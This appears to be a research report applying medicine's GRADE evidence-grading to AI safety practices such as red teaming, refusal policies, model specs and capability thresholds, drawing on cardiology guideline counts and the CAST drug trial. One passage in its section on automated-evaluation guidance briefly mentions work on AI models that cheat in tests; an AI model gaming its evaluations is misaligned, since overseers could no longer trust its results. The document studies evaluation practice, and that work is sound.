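# Grading the evidence behind AI safety practices and model behaviour specifications

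## What does it mean to grade the evidence for a safety practice?

AI safety practices are measures that developers take to reduce harm from their AI models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A practice can be a test, a safeguard, a training rule or a review. Developers adopt some practices because a researcher has compared models with and without them and measured the difference. They adopt others because experienced people think them sensible, or because the developer has decided how its product should behave.

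Grading the evidence for a safety practice means stating, on a fixed scale, how confident the evidence allows us to be about the practice's effect. Medicine has long done this for treatments, today mostly through a system called GRADE. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) reports that more than 110 guideline organisations endorse it. Doing the same for AI first requires identifying the practices, what kind of evidence could support each one, and what a test of each would need to measure.

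### Four kinds of practice

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its failures, usually before release. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the method from its military origins to cybersecurity and AI, and criticises AI red teams for mostly hunting for flaws in a single model and overlooking the people and systems around it. The attackers may be subject specialists, hired crowdworkers or other language models that generate attacks automatically. Some look for any bad behaviour, and others for one danger, such as a threat to national security. Developers often keep the details private (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). A common score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce output the graders judge harmful. Red-team results support only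 some claims about safety, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates which ones.

A refusal policy is a developer's set of rules on which requests a model should decline or answer only in part. Such a policy would rule out giving working instructions for a nerve agent, but would probably allow answering a student's question about what nerve agents do to the body. Anthropic's safeguards team writes a usage policy that defines how people should and should not use its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the team also influencing training, testing for harmful outputs and enforcing the policy in real time. A policy can also be too strict, so any assessment has to count over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request, as a failure.

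A model specification, or spec, is a published document describing how a developer intends its models to behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's spec covers refusals, tone, honesty and what to do when instructions conflict. It separates hard rules, which users and business customers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a hard rule prevents the model from helping a user make a bomb, but the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse has lower authority. Developers around the world now publish specs, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write one.

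Safety frameworks govern what a company does more than how its model responds in a conversation. They set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In late 2025, Anthropic's framework had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer whose model approaches such a threshold commits to protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and limiting what the released version will help with. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. All twelve included safeguards on released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development.

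### Three grounds for a rule

Controlled evidence means results from a comparison in which someone varied the practice and either held other conditions fixed or assigned them at random. For example, an earlier version of OpenAI's spec included a rule that the model should show its working before answering a hard calculation. A tester can give one model the same thousand problems with and without the rule, then count the correct answers. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the rule caused it. Such evidence can become outdated. OpenAI reports that its newer models learn to show their work during training, so a tester repeating the comparison today might find that the rule adds nothing.

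Now suppose a chatbot follows a different rule: if a user describes chest pain, tell them to call an ambulance before saying anything else. An emergency doctor might well propose this rule and be right. But until somebody compares what happens to users with and without it, the rule rests on expert opinion, meaning the judgement of experienced people.

Even after decades, medicine has no shared definition of expert opinion. Nagavci, Gáspár and Lakatos (2025), in *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines*, read the methods manuals of 98 medical societies and found no common definition, although 65 mentioned expert opinion and 47 of those used it to fill gaps in the evidence. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman draw a clearer distinction in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*. A surgeon who reports operating on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, is giving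 evidence, while one who says that the operation works is giving an opinion. The surgeon's report is weak evidence, since nobody knows how many of the 100 would have survived without the operation, but other people can inspect it and notice the weakness.

A red-teamer's report that a filter stopped 190 of 200 attacks is evidence, while a bare assertion that the filter makes the model safe is opinion. Some of the industry's written guidance began closer to opinion. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum's first advice on such evaluations, drew on interviews and workshops with specialists from the forum's own member companies and acknowledged that there was little scientific consensus to draw on.

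The remaining questions are choices of values. Under OpenAI's spec, a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without first having to justify the business ethically. An experiment could measure how users react to a lecture about smoking, and even whether it deters any of them from founding the company, but it could not establish whether a chatbot ought to try to deter them. OpenAI concedes the general point when it says that the meaning of "helpful and safe" is the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making".

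Real rules usually mix these grounds. The chest-pain rule combines a factual belief, that prompting people to call early saves lives, with a judgement that some needless ambulance calls are acceptable in return. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, object to contrasting evidence-based guidelines with consensus-based ones, because both kinds need consensus. In their view, what matters is whether the recommendations agree with the underlying evidence. For an AI rule, then, an assessor has to identify the claim about effects and grade that claim.

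### Obeying a rule and benefiting from it

Whether a model obeys a rule and whether the rule reduces harm are separate questions that people easily confuse. Alongside its account of the spec, OpenAI released test scenarios intended to cover as many of the spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. A high score means the model behaves as the spec prescribes, which is useful to know and is what OpenAI says the tests are for. But every model is scored against the same spec, so the scores cannot show whether a model trained on a different spec would have done less harm.

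The chest-pain rule shows how much harder it is to test benefit than obedience. A developer can check obedience by writing a few hundred conversations in which somebody mentions chest pain, running them through the model, and counting the replies that open with advice to call an ambulance. This might take an afternoon. To check benefit, the developer would have to assign real users at random to a chatbot with or without the rule, then find out who called an ambulance, who reached hospital in time, and how many ambulances went out to people with indigestion. That trial would need a great many users, a long wait and an ethics committee.

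A model can follow a useless rule perfectly, so compliance alone doesn't show that a rule reduces harm. It is easier to miss that a good rule can look useless in a trial because the model ignored it half the time. Compliance is therefore worth measuring even for someone who cares only about harm, because a disappointing trial is hard to interpret without that measurement.

### From rule to harm

For a written rule to prevent harm, it has to change the model's output, the output has to change what the user does, and that change has to reduce harm.

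Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help breaking into computer systems, and a new rule raises the number of refusals from 600 to 950. The model now refuses 350 people it would previously have helped. If nine in ten of them get equivalent help elsewhere, 35 go without. If one in ten of those 35 would have carried out a successful attack, the rule has prevented three or four attacks. If all 350 had found equivalent help elsewhere, the rule would have prevented no attacks, but the refusal rate would still have risen by 35 percentage points.

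People who are refused help could realistically find it elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The sum above also leaves out security staff who asked similar questions to protect their own systems and were refused too.

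In that example the refusal rate is a surrogate outcome, a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters. Attack success rate is another. Medical researchers use surrogates because trials that measure them can be much shorter and enrol far fewer patients, as Lima and colleagues explain. Doctors have good reason to trust some surrogates. Lower blood pressure does nothing for a patient in itself, but trials had amply shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes. Ellenberg (1993) could therefore say, in *Surrogate endpoints*, that a new blood-pressure drug need only be shown to lower blood pressure.

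Other surrogate outcomes have misled badly. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials of 1989 and 1992, treatment suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths from them. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* treats the case as a classic warning. Suppressing irregular beats was a plausible goal, as was lowering blood pressure, but for blood pressure researchers had already followed patients through to heart attacks and strokes. A refusal rate needs the same sort of link to real-world harm before anyone can treat it as a measure of harm prevented.

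Lima and colleagues suggest spotting a surrogate outcome by asking whether patients would still want a treatment that brings harms and burdens if that outcome were the only one to improve. The same test suggests that an AI model's refusal rate is a surrogate, since presumably no one would accept extra refusals of harmless requests if more refusals led to no fewer attacks and no fewer people hurt.

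### Certainty of evidence and strength of advice

GRADE uses two separate ratings. Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be that the measured effect of a practice is close to the true one. Strength of recommendation is how firmly a guideline panel advises the practice, which depends on harms, costs and values as well as on certainty.

A walker finds a mushroom in the woods and cannot identify it. The evidence that it is poisonous is very poor, but the advice not to eat it is still strong, because a mistake could be fatal and the walker loses almost nothing by going without. A mycologist then identifies it as a safe species with a bitter taste. Certainty is now high, but the advice is weak, because whether to eat it depends on whether the walker likes the taste.

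Strong recommendations based on poor evidence are still the exception. Lima and colleagues tell clinicians to treat them as a warning sign, since someone unsure of a treatment's benefits and harms can seldom be sure that the benefits are larger. They allow a few exceptions, including one for potential catastrophic harm. AI developers will want to use that exception often, sometimes with good reason. It is also an obvious loophole, because almost any restriction on a model sounds compelling once someone links it to a catastrophe.

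### Why the question is pressing in 2026

AI models change faster than researchers can finish careful studies of them. OpenAI usually writes its spec to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead. A trial that takes a year to run and report may well describe a model that people no longer use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the field's lack of a stable scientific consensus to this pace of change.

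Governments and developers are turning informal habits into standards. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed what companies were doing or considering and expressly mandated none of it. In October 2026 AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* did not seek to impose requirements either, but offered to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. California has gone further with a law, Senate Bill 53, under which large developers design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

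*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers face an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench policies that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Grades may offer a way through, since a regulator could adopt a practice now, mark the evidence for it as poor, and set a date to review it. Whether that would work depends on several open questions. How much controlled evidence supports current practices, and does any of it measure actual harm rather than only the model's output? What do the practices without it rest on, and how would an assessor trained on medical guidelines grade them? How long would a grade stay valid once the developer replaces the model? Would grading lead to better standards, or mostly to more paperwork? And how useful could a grade be when the catastrophe in question has never happened,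 or when, as with the tobacco rule, the disagreement is over values?

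## How does medicine grade evidence, and what did the grades reveal?

Doctors commonly used the heart drugs described earlier, and the biological reasoning behind them made sense, but the drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed irregular beats. This episode explains much of what guideline writers now look for in evidence.

### Why expert agreement was not enough

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start too early, in the heart's lower chambers. In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) noted that these beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Doctors reasoned that since the drugs suppressed the beats, they should also save lives.

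The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that reasoning. Its investigators first tried patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine while monitoring their heartbeats. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those patients entered the main comparison, in which the investigators randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. So every randomised patient had already responded to a drug by the measure doctors had been relying on.

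The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. The final count included 432 patients on encainide and 425 on its placebo, and 323 on flecainide and 318 on its placebo. The patients had been in the trial for ten months on average.

| Cause of death | Active drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
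| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the same totals, which mean that 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should use neither drug in heart attack survivors whose extra beats cause few or no symptoms, even though the drugs may suppress the beats at first.

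A cardiologist could hardly have discovered this from experience, because about 92 of every 100 patients on the drugs were still alive at the end of the trial. Only the placebo group showed that, without the drugs, the number would have been 96 or 97.

### Asking a question that evidence can answer

The GRADE working group formed in 2000, when several grading systems were already in use. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) criticises those older systems for failing to separate the quality of the evidence from the strength of the advice, and for hiding the judgements that went into each.

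A GRADE panel first frames its question in four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025), the first article in a series on the method's essentials, gives detailed guidance on this step. The heart trial's question was whether, among people with extra beats after a heart attack (population), encainide and flecainide (intervention), compared with placebo (comparison), change the number who die (outcome). A broader question, such as "Do heart rhythm drugs work?", is too vague to grade.

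The panel then lists every outcome that matters to patients, including harms, and labels each one either critical or important but not critical. If cardiologists had done this in 1985, they would have labelled death critical and probably left a more regular heart trace off the list.

Next, reviewers search systematically for all the relevant studies and combine the results into one estimate per outcome, with a range of uncertainty. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews and has adopted GRADE, allows up to seven outcomes in its summary tables.

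Each certainty rating covers one outcome across all the studies that measured it, so a single trial can support different ratings for different outcomes. If the staff assessing patients know who received the drug, that knowledge may bias their quality-of-life scores but can hardly affect their count of deaths.

### Moving the rating down and up

Certainty of evidence has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that observational evidence starts lower because statistical adjustment can't fully remove differences between patients. People who choose a treatment, or whose doctors choose it for them, may have been healthier or sicker than other patients to begin with.

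Evidence from a series of treated patients with no comparison group nearly always drops to very low certainty. The exception is evidence of harms that only the treatment could cause. One study followed more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy and found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Hardly anyone's bowel perforates spontaneously in a given month, so the study gives high-certainty evidence without a control group.

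From the starting level, raters can move down for any of five reasons.

Risk of bias means flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting staff foresee which treatment the next patient would get, or losing track of participants. Raters can keep the rating unchanged when some studies are weak, if they can rely on sounder ones. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, six weaker trials suggested that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, while three sounder and larger trials suggested one day. The reviewers used only the sounder trials and did not lower the certainty rating. Reviewers of an antibiotic for gum disease did lower it, because weak trials carried 85% of the weight in their analysis.

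Imprecision means the range of uncertainty is too wide to guide a decision. The one sound trial of that antibiotic enrolled 28 patients, and its results were compatible with either a substantial reduction in bleeding gums or a large increase.

Inconsistency means that studies of the same question give different answers for no apparent reason. Indirectness means that the patients, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those the decision concerns. The evidence for the heart drugs was very indirect because it was about heartbeats, while the decision concerned deaths.

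Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials looked positive.

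Raters raise ratings less often, and mainly for observational studies. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists three grounds for doing so. The most intuitive is a very large effect, because hidden differences between patients can easily produce a 20% gap in death rates but seldom a fivefold one. Raters consider raising the rating one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold.

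Raters may also raise the grade when a bigger dose brings a bigger effect. Among men who had radiotherapy after prostate surgery, each additional unit of radiation went with a 2% rise in survival without relapse. But such a pattern can mislead. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the higher their rate of pancreatic cancer. Smoking explained the link, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

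The remaining ground is that any leftover bias would have worked against the result. Suppose doctors gave a new treatment mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still did better than the rest. A fairer comparison would presumably have favoured the treatment even more. *Core GRADE 4*, which is meant to be simple, leaves this ground out, but the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* includes it among the eight factors that anyone claiming to use the system must consider.

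A final rating applies to a particular claim, such as that the true effect is above some threshold, so a panel needs to state the claim it is rating. The same evidence might make a panel very sure that a drug prevents some strokes but much less sure that it prevents enough to justify the side effects.

### From a rating to advice

A panel decides what to recommend only after rating the evidence. It can recommend for or against a treatment, either strongly or conditionally ("weakly" in older documents). *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) gives most weight to the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness are secondary when the advice is for an individual patient, and matter more when it is for a whole population. Panels normally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty.

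A recommendation can be weak even when the evidence behind it is strong. Several randomised trials showed that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months on average for patients with one type of advanced, inoperable lung cancer. Schünemann and colleagues treat this as high-quality evidence, but accept that a panel may recommend the combination only weakly, because some patients would rather live a few months less than have chemotherapy.

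Babies' sleeping position is a good example for a complete grading. Guyatt and colleagues cite a review of observational studies that compared babies who slept on their fronts with those who slept on their backs. The odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for front sleepers (range of uncertainty 2.98 to 6.68). Guyatt and colleagues judge that this warrants raising the certainty of the evidence by one level. The other entries below assume that a panel found no reason to lower the certainty.

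| Step | Judgement | Certainty after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Question | In young babies, does sleeping on the front rather than the back raise the risk of sudden infant death? | Not yet rated |
| Starting level | The studies are observational | Low |
| Risk of bias | No serious flaws beyond those common to all observational studies | Low |
| Inconsistency | The studies broadly agree | Low |
| Indirectness | The studies counted deaths, in the babies the advice is for | Low |
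| Imprecision | Even the bottom of the range, 2.98, is a large effect | Low |
| Publication bias | No sign of missing studies | Low |
| Large effect | 4.46 is above the threshold of 2 but below 5, so up one level | Moderate |
| Dose and response | Does not apply, since a baby lies either on its front or on its back | Moderate |
| Bias against the result | No clear case for it | Moderate |

To turn this into advice, the panel needs to know how many deaths back sleeping would prevent. Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 babies who sleep on their backs die this way. About 22 in every 10,000 front sleepers would die, which is 17 more. Turning a baby over is free, and almost every parent would accept some fussing at bedtime to avoid that risk. The panel would also have to grade the evidence on possible harms of back sleeping, such as choking. If it found no substantial harm, it would strongly recommend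 putting babies to sleep on their backs, based on moderate-certainty evidence that includes no randomised trials.

### Advice that nobody grades

GRADE panels may issue advice as an ungraded "good practice statement" when attaching a grade would look silly. Examples include telling nurses to clean the skin with antiseptic before an injection and stating that women have a right to full information about contraception. *Good or best practice statements* (2022) describes the typical case as one where a panel is highly certain that the benefits outweigh the harms but has only indirect evidence. One informal test is to state the alternative and see whether it sounds absurd.

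In March 2026, Dewidar, Akl and colleagues sorted good practice statements into three categories in *GRADE Guidance*, according to whether they rest on ethics and human rights, essential principles and practices, or established science. Panels must also consider the consequences of putting a statement into effect. IR Sant Pau, a Barcelona research institute that took part in the work, says in *New Criteria Established to Distinguish Good Practice Statements and Evidence-Based Recommendations* that some guidelines had used the label "good practice statement" for recommendations whose evidence nobody had explicitly assessed.

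Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, describes how this happens. A panel wants to make a strong recommendation, searches for evidence, finds that it is poor, and reissues the advice as good practice. The label lets the panel keep advice that its own search failed to support. Norris would forbid this switch. If a question calls for a review of research, the answer should be graded, however embarrassing the grade.

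Norris blames GRADE itself for part of the problem. Showing that a screening programme saves lives may take one set of studies to show that the test finds disease early and another to show that early treatment helps. Norris argues that GRADE has no general method for grading such a chain, so raters call the evidence indirect and rate it low even when every link is strong. A panel that knows the evidence is strong is then tempted to drop the grade. She proposes replacing good practice statements with several separately labelled types of advice, so that a claim about patients' rights no longer shares a label with a claim about physics. Her typology still needs testing with the people who write and use guidelines, but readers should be told why a recommendation has no grade.

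### The letter grades of cardiology

Heart specialists use an older and simpler scheme. The American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and the European Society of Cardiology long shared a version in which level A meant several randomised trials or one large one, level B meant a single randomised trial or observational studies, and level C meant expert opinion. Each recommendation also has a class, from I ("should do") to III ("should not do"), with two degrees of "perhaps" in between.

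The letter grade reflects the kind and number of studies behind a recommendation. A GRADE rating also starts from the kind of study, but raters then adjust it for each outcome, based on how well researchers ran the studies and whether they measured the right thing. The two schemes could easily lead to different ratings of the evidence on sleeping babies, because the letter scheme gives observational studies a B no matter how large the effect is.

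Both schemes grade the evidence separately from the recommendation. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* reproduces the American rule that any class of recommendation may be paired with any level of evidence, and that a recommendation based on level C evidence is not necessarily weak.

The Americans have since split level B into randomised and non-randomised evidence. The Europeans have gone further. *2024 Revision of the level of evidence grading system* (Jüni, Antoniou and colleagues, 2025) normally requires at least two adequately large trials, free from major bias, for an A. Chance alone must also be likely to produce the combined result less than once in 200 tries. This brings the letter grades closer to GRADE, because a badly run trial no longer counts for as much as a good one.

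### What the counts showed

Cardiology guidelines use a letter to grade the evidence behind every recommendation, so anyone can count how many received each grade. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019), in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, counted the grades in all 51 comprehensive guidelines from the American and European societies that were in force in February 2019 and met the study's criteria. They excluded short updates and consensus papers. One researcher recorded the class and letter of each of the 6,329 recommendations, and another checked them.

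| | American societies | European society |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 26 | 25 |
| Recommendations | 2,930 | 3,399 |
| Level A | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Level B | 50.0% | 31.0% |
| Level C | 41.5% | 54.8% |
| Level A among firm advice (classes I and III) | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| Level C among firm advice (classes I and III) | 38.2% | 49.6% |

Cardiology runs many large trials, yet only about one in nine of its recommendations reached the top level of evidence. Firm recommendations reached that level only slightly more often. Half of the European recommendations that told doctors they should or should not do something rested on evidence graded C.

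Level B evidence was also weaker than the label suggests. In eight American guidelines published after level B was split, only 144 of the 543 level B recommendations rested on randomised data.

However, Fanaroff and colleagues define level C as expert opinion only, while the societies' own definitions are broader. According to *Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy management*, the European level C also includes small studies, retrospective studies and registries, and the American one includes limited data. The shares of recommendations with no research behind them must therefore be lower than 41.5% and 54.8%, but the count doesn't show by how much.

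The share of recommendations at level A did not rise over time. A review in 2009 had found about 11% of American recommendations at level A and called for cheaper, better coordinated trials. Fanaroff and colleagues later compared 16 current American guidelines and 16 European ones with their previous editions. The median share at level A fell from 11.7% to 9.0% in the American guidelines and from 17.6% to 15.1% in the European ones. In the American guidelines, level C also fell, from 51.9% to 36.7%, while level B rose. The researchers suspect that much of this shift came from large new databases, which allow more observational studies.

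Cardiologists may still have learned a lot in the decade these figures cover. A trial that settles one question can raise several new ones, each of which enters the next guideline with a B or a C. Some well-supported advice also drops out when better treatments replace it. Fanaroff and colleagues checked the absolute number of level A recommendations, in case an increase in weaker advice was hiding progress. The median rose only from 10.5 to 11.5 in American guidelines and fell from 26 to 21 in European ones.

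A newer count by Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, found similar results. It covered 76 guidelines published between 2013 and 2024, and rated 14.1% of recommendations at level A and 46.0% at level C, with no clear trend. Of the 47 European guidelines, 45 did not report a systematic search for studies. A level A grade in one of those 45 guidelines shows that supporting trials exist, but readers cannot tell whether anyone looked for trials with contrary results.

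The strength of the evidence varied widely by type of advice. *Levels of evidence supporting drug, device, and other recommendations* (Fanaroff, Fudim and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of 2,934 American recommendations, found level A support for 14.7% of advice about drugs, 5.5% of advice about devices, 2.6% of advice about surgery, and 5.0% of advice on organising health services and on policy. The share was highest for lifestyle and counselling, at 25.9%, and there is usually no product to sell in that category, so commercial incentives to run trials can't fully explain the differences.

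Other specialties have similar gaps. Fanaroff and colleagues cite reviews across medicine and surgery which found that, overall, very few recommendations had good evidence from several trials. Specialties use different scales, which makes exact comparisons difficult. In infectious disease, *Quality of guidelines for infection management in sepsis* had to translate the codes of different guidelines into GRADE before comparing them. Experts in that field also sometimes have to give advice before any direct evidence exists. In early 2020 nobody had studied treatments for COVID-19, so guideline writers had to work from research on related viruses. Norris approves of their decision to present this advice as recommendations, which can be graded, rather than as good practice.

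### Did low grades predict mistakes?

One way to check whether higher evidence grades mean more reliable advice is to see what happens to each recommendation in the next edition of its guideline. Fanaroff and colleagues cite a review that did this for class I recommendations in cardiology. The next edition downgraded or reversed more than 25% of those based on expert opinion alone, 19% of those based on a single trial or observational studies, and under 10% of those with better evidence.

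So a doctor would have been right to trust a recommendation graded A more than one graded C. Nearly three-quarters of the opinion-based advice survived, but advice can survive either because it is right or because nobody has tested it, and advice without trials behind it is the least likely to have been tested. For example, a review of this sort done before 1989 would have counted the use of drugs to suppress extra heartbeats among the advice that survived.

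## Where do today's safety norms come from?

Cardiology guidelines mark each recommendation with a letter that roughly indicates what evidence supports it. AI safety guidance generally doesn't, so a reader who wants to know what a norm is based on has to trace it back to the people who wrote it down and check what they relied on.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple model of how a norm develops. Companies try out different ways of governing themselves, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on those practices, and legislators turn the standards into law. In practice, the steps often overlap. A practice can go from company habit to law without anyone comparing outcomes with and without it.

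### The survey and the lists of 2023

To help best practices emerge, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts in April and May 2023 to say what developers of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) should do. Fifty-one replied (55.4%) and rated up to 50 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including red teaming, outside audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities. The most disputed statement, with 16.2% disagreeing, was that companies should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing one.

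The survey's design probably explains some of this agreement. Schuett and colleagues took many of the statements from what the companies were already doing or planning, and about half of the respondents worked at those companies. Company staff agreed more than academics did, with an average score of 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from -2 to 2. The statements were also abstract, so two people could both favour red teaming while disagreeing about how long it should last and what result should stop a release. Schuett and colleagues suspect that this raised agreement, but they accept it because others can work out the details later. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement.

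The survey is good evidence of which practices specialists favoured in the spring of 2023. It is very little evidence of which ones work, because respondents said whether companies should adopt each practice but did not estimate how much harm it would prevent or report what they had seen that convinced them.

That October, ahead of its AI Safety Summit, the UK government published a list of nine "emerging processes". Many leading companies had already committed to six of these in July, including red teaming, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated material. The government described the processes as promising ideas from companies, academics and civil society, and warned that some "may ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable".

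The Frontier Model Forum, whose early advice came from interviews and workshops at its member companies, made more specific claims. It told evaluators to ask a model the same thing in several different ways, because small changes of wording can greatly change the answer. Its example paired a question about making an explosive device with one about making fireworks at home. The advice is very likely right, but the forum gave no measurements, so an evaluator who follows it still doesn't know how many wordings to use. This kind of claim is also among the easiest in the field to test. The forum again set out emerging industry practice in a later report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which it described as a snapshot.

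### How capability thresholds reached the statute book

Capability thresholds, the trigger points in companies' safety frameworks, went from proposal to legal duty in little more than two years. A company piloted the first framework in September 2023, and the next month the UK government included thresholds in its list. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds.

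None of these steps required anyone to show that thresholds reduce harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts how many companies include each element, which is useful to legislators who want to know what the industry will tolerate. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of model weights, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. These counts don't show whether a practice works, because a practice can also spread when it is easy to adopt or when companies copy one another.

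The companies also agree less than the counts suggest. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Google DeepMind's if it adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft sorts models into qualitative levels, while xAI relies heavily on numerical test scores. One model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. As with the survey, the companies agree most that there should be a threshold, and a regulator can't learn from that where to set it.

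### What the newest guidance cites

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It is for outside evaluators who run automated tests, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the document's completion in July and said that agreed methods should make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

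The network makes 35 bulleted recommendations. The table sorts them by the sources each one cites, based on those sources' titles and descriptions.

| What the recommendation cites | Number |
|---|---|
| An experiment | 1 |
| Work on analysing test records, or on models that cheat in tests | 3 |
| Other guidance, methods or policy documents | 6 |
| Nothing | 25 |
| Total | 35 |

The one experiment comes from AISI, which found that models complete more hacking tasks when evaluators give them a bigger budget. This supports the advice to report how much reasoning effort a model was allowed. It is controlled evidence because the evaluators varied the budget and measured how the success rate changed.

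The other recommendations still have some support. The network sends readers to a longer American draft for details, and its bibliography lists 27 works, including several that no individual recommendation cites. Some of the advice also needs no experiment to justify it. For example, evaluators who adjust their prompts until a model does well should report its score on fresh questions, because its score on the old ones will be inflated. Statisticians have understood this for decades, and a GRADE panel could reasonably issue it as an ungraded good practice statement.

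Other recommendations depend on checkable facts. The network calls reusing the same questions one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of testing, but gives no figure for how common it is. It suggests setting aside 70–80% of the questions for adjusting prompts, and describes the percentages in a footnote as a rule of thumb. It also advises evaluators to compare an automated marker's scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The main text gives no indication of how often the two disagree, although that would determine how large the sample should be.

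The American draft does not settle these matters. NIST, the US standards agency that wrote it, calls it preliminary and says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says that its own contribution to the network's guidance drew on the experience of network members. The guidance can therefore mostly be traced no further than the experience of professional evaluators. They may well be right, but they have not published enough for an outsider to check.

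The network's document leaves out red teaming, uplift trials (experiments on how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks) and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow all 35 recommendations, measure a model's abilities accurately, and still not know which safeguards reduce harm. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that network members and companies were still discussing whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning explicit theories of how the ability or behaviour being measured could lead to real-world harm.

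AISI bases its October 2026 call for technical best practice on its own experience, citing three years of testing and researching advanced models. It argues that progress has outpaced several established practices and that risks now appear while a model is still in development. AISI has more experience of testing other people's models than most organisations. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Its experience is therefore limited to what companies have let it see. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this missing power among ten gaps to fill. The ten also include independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release.

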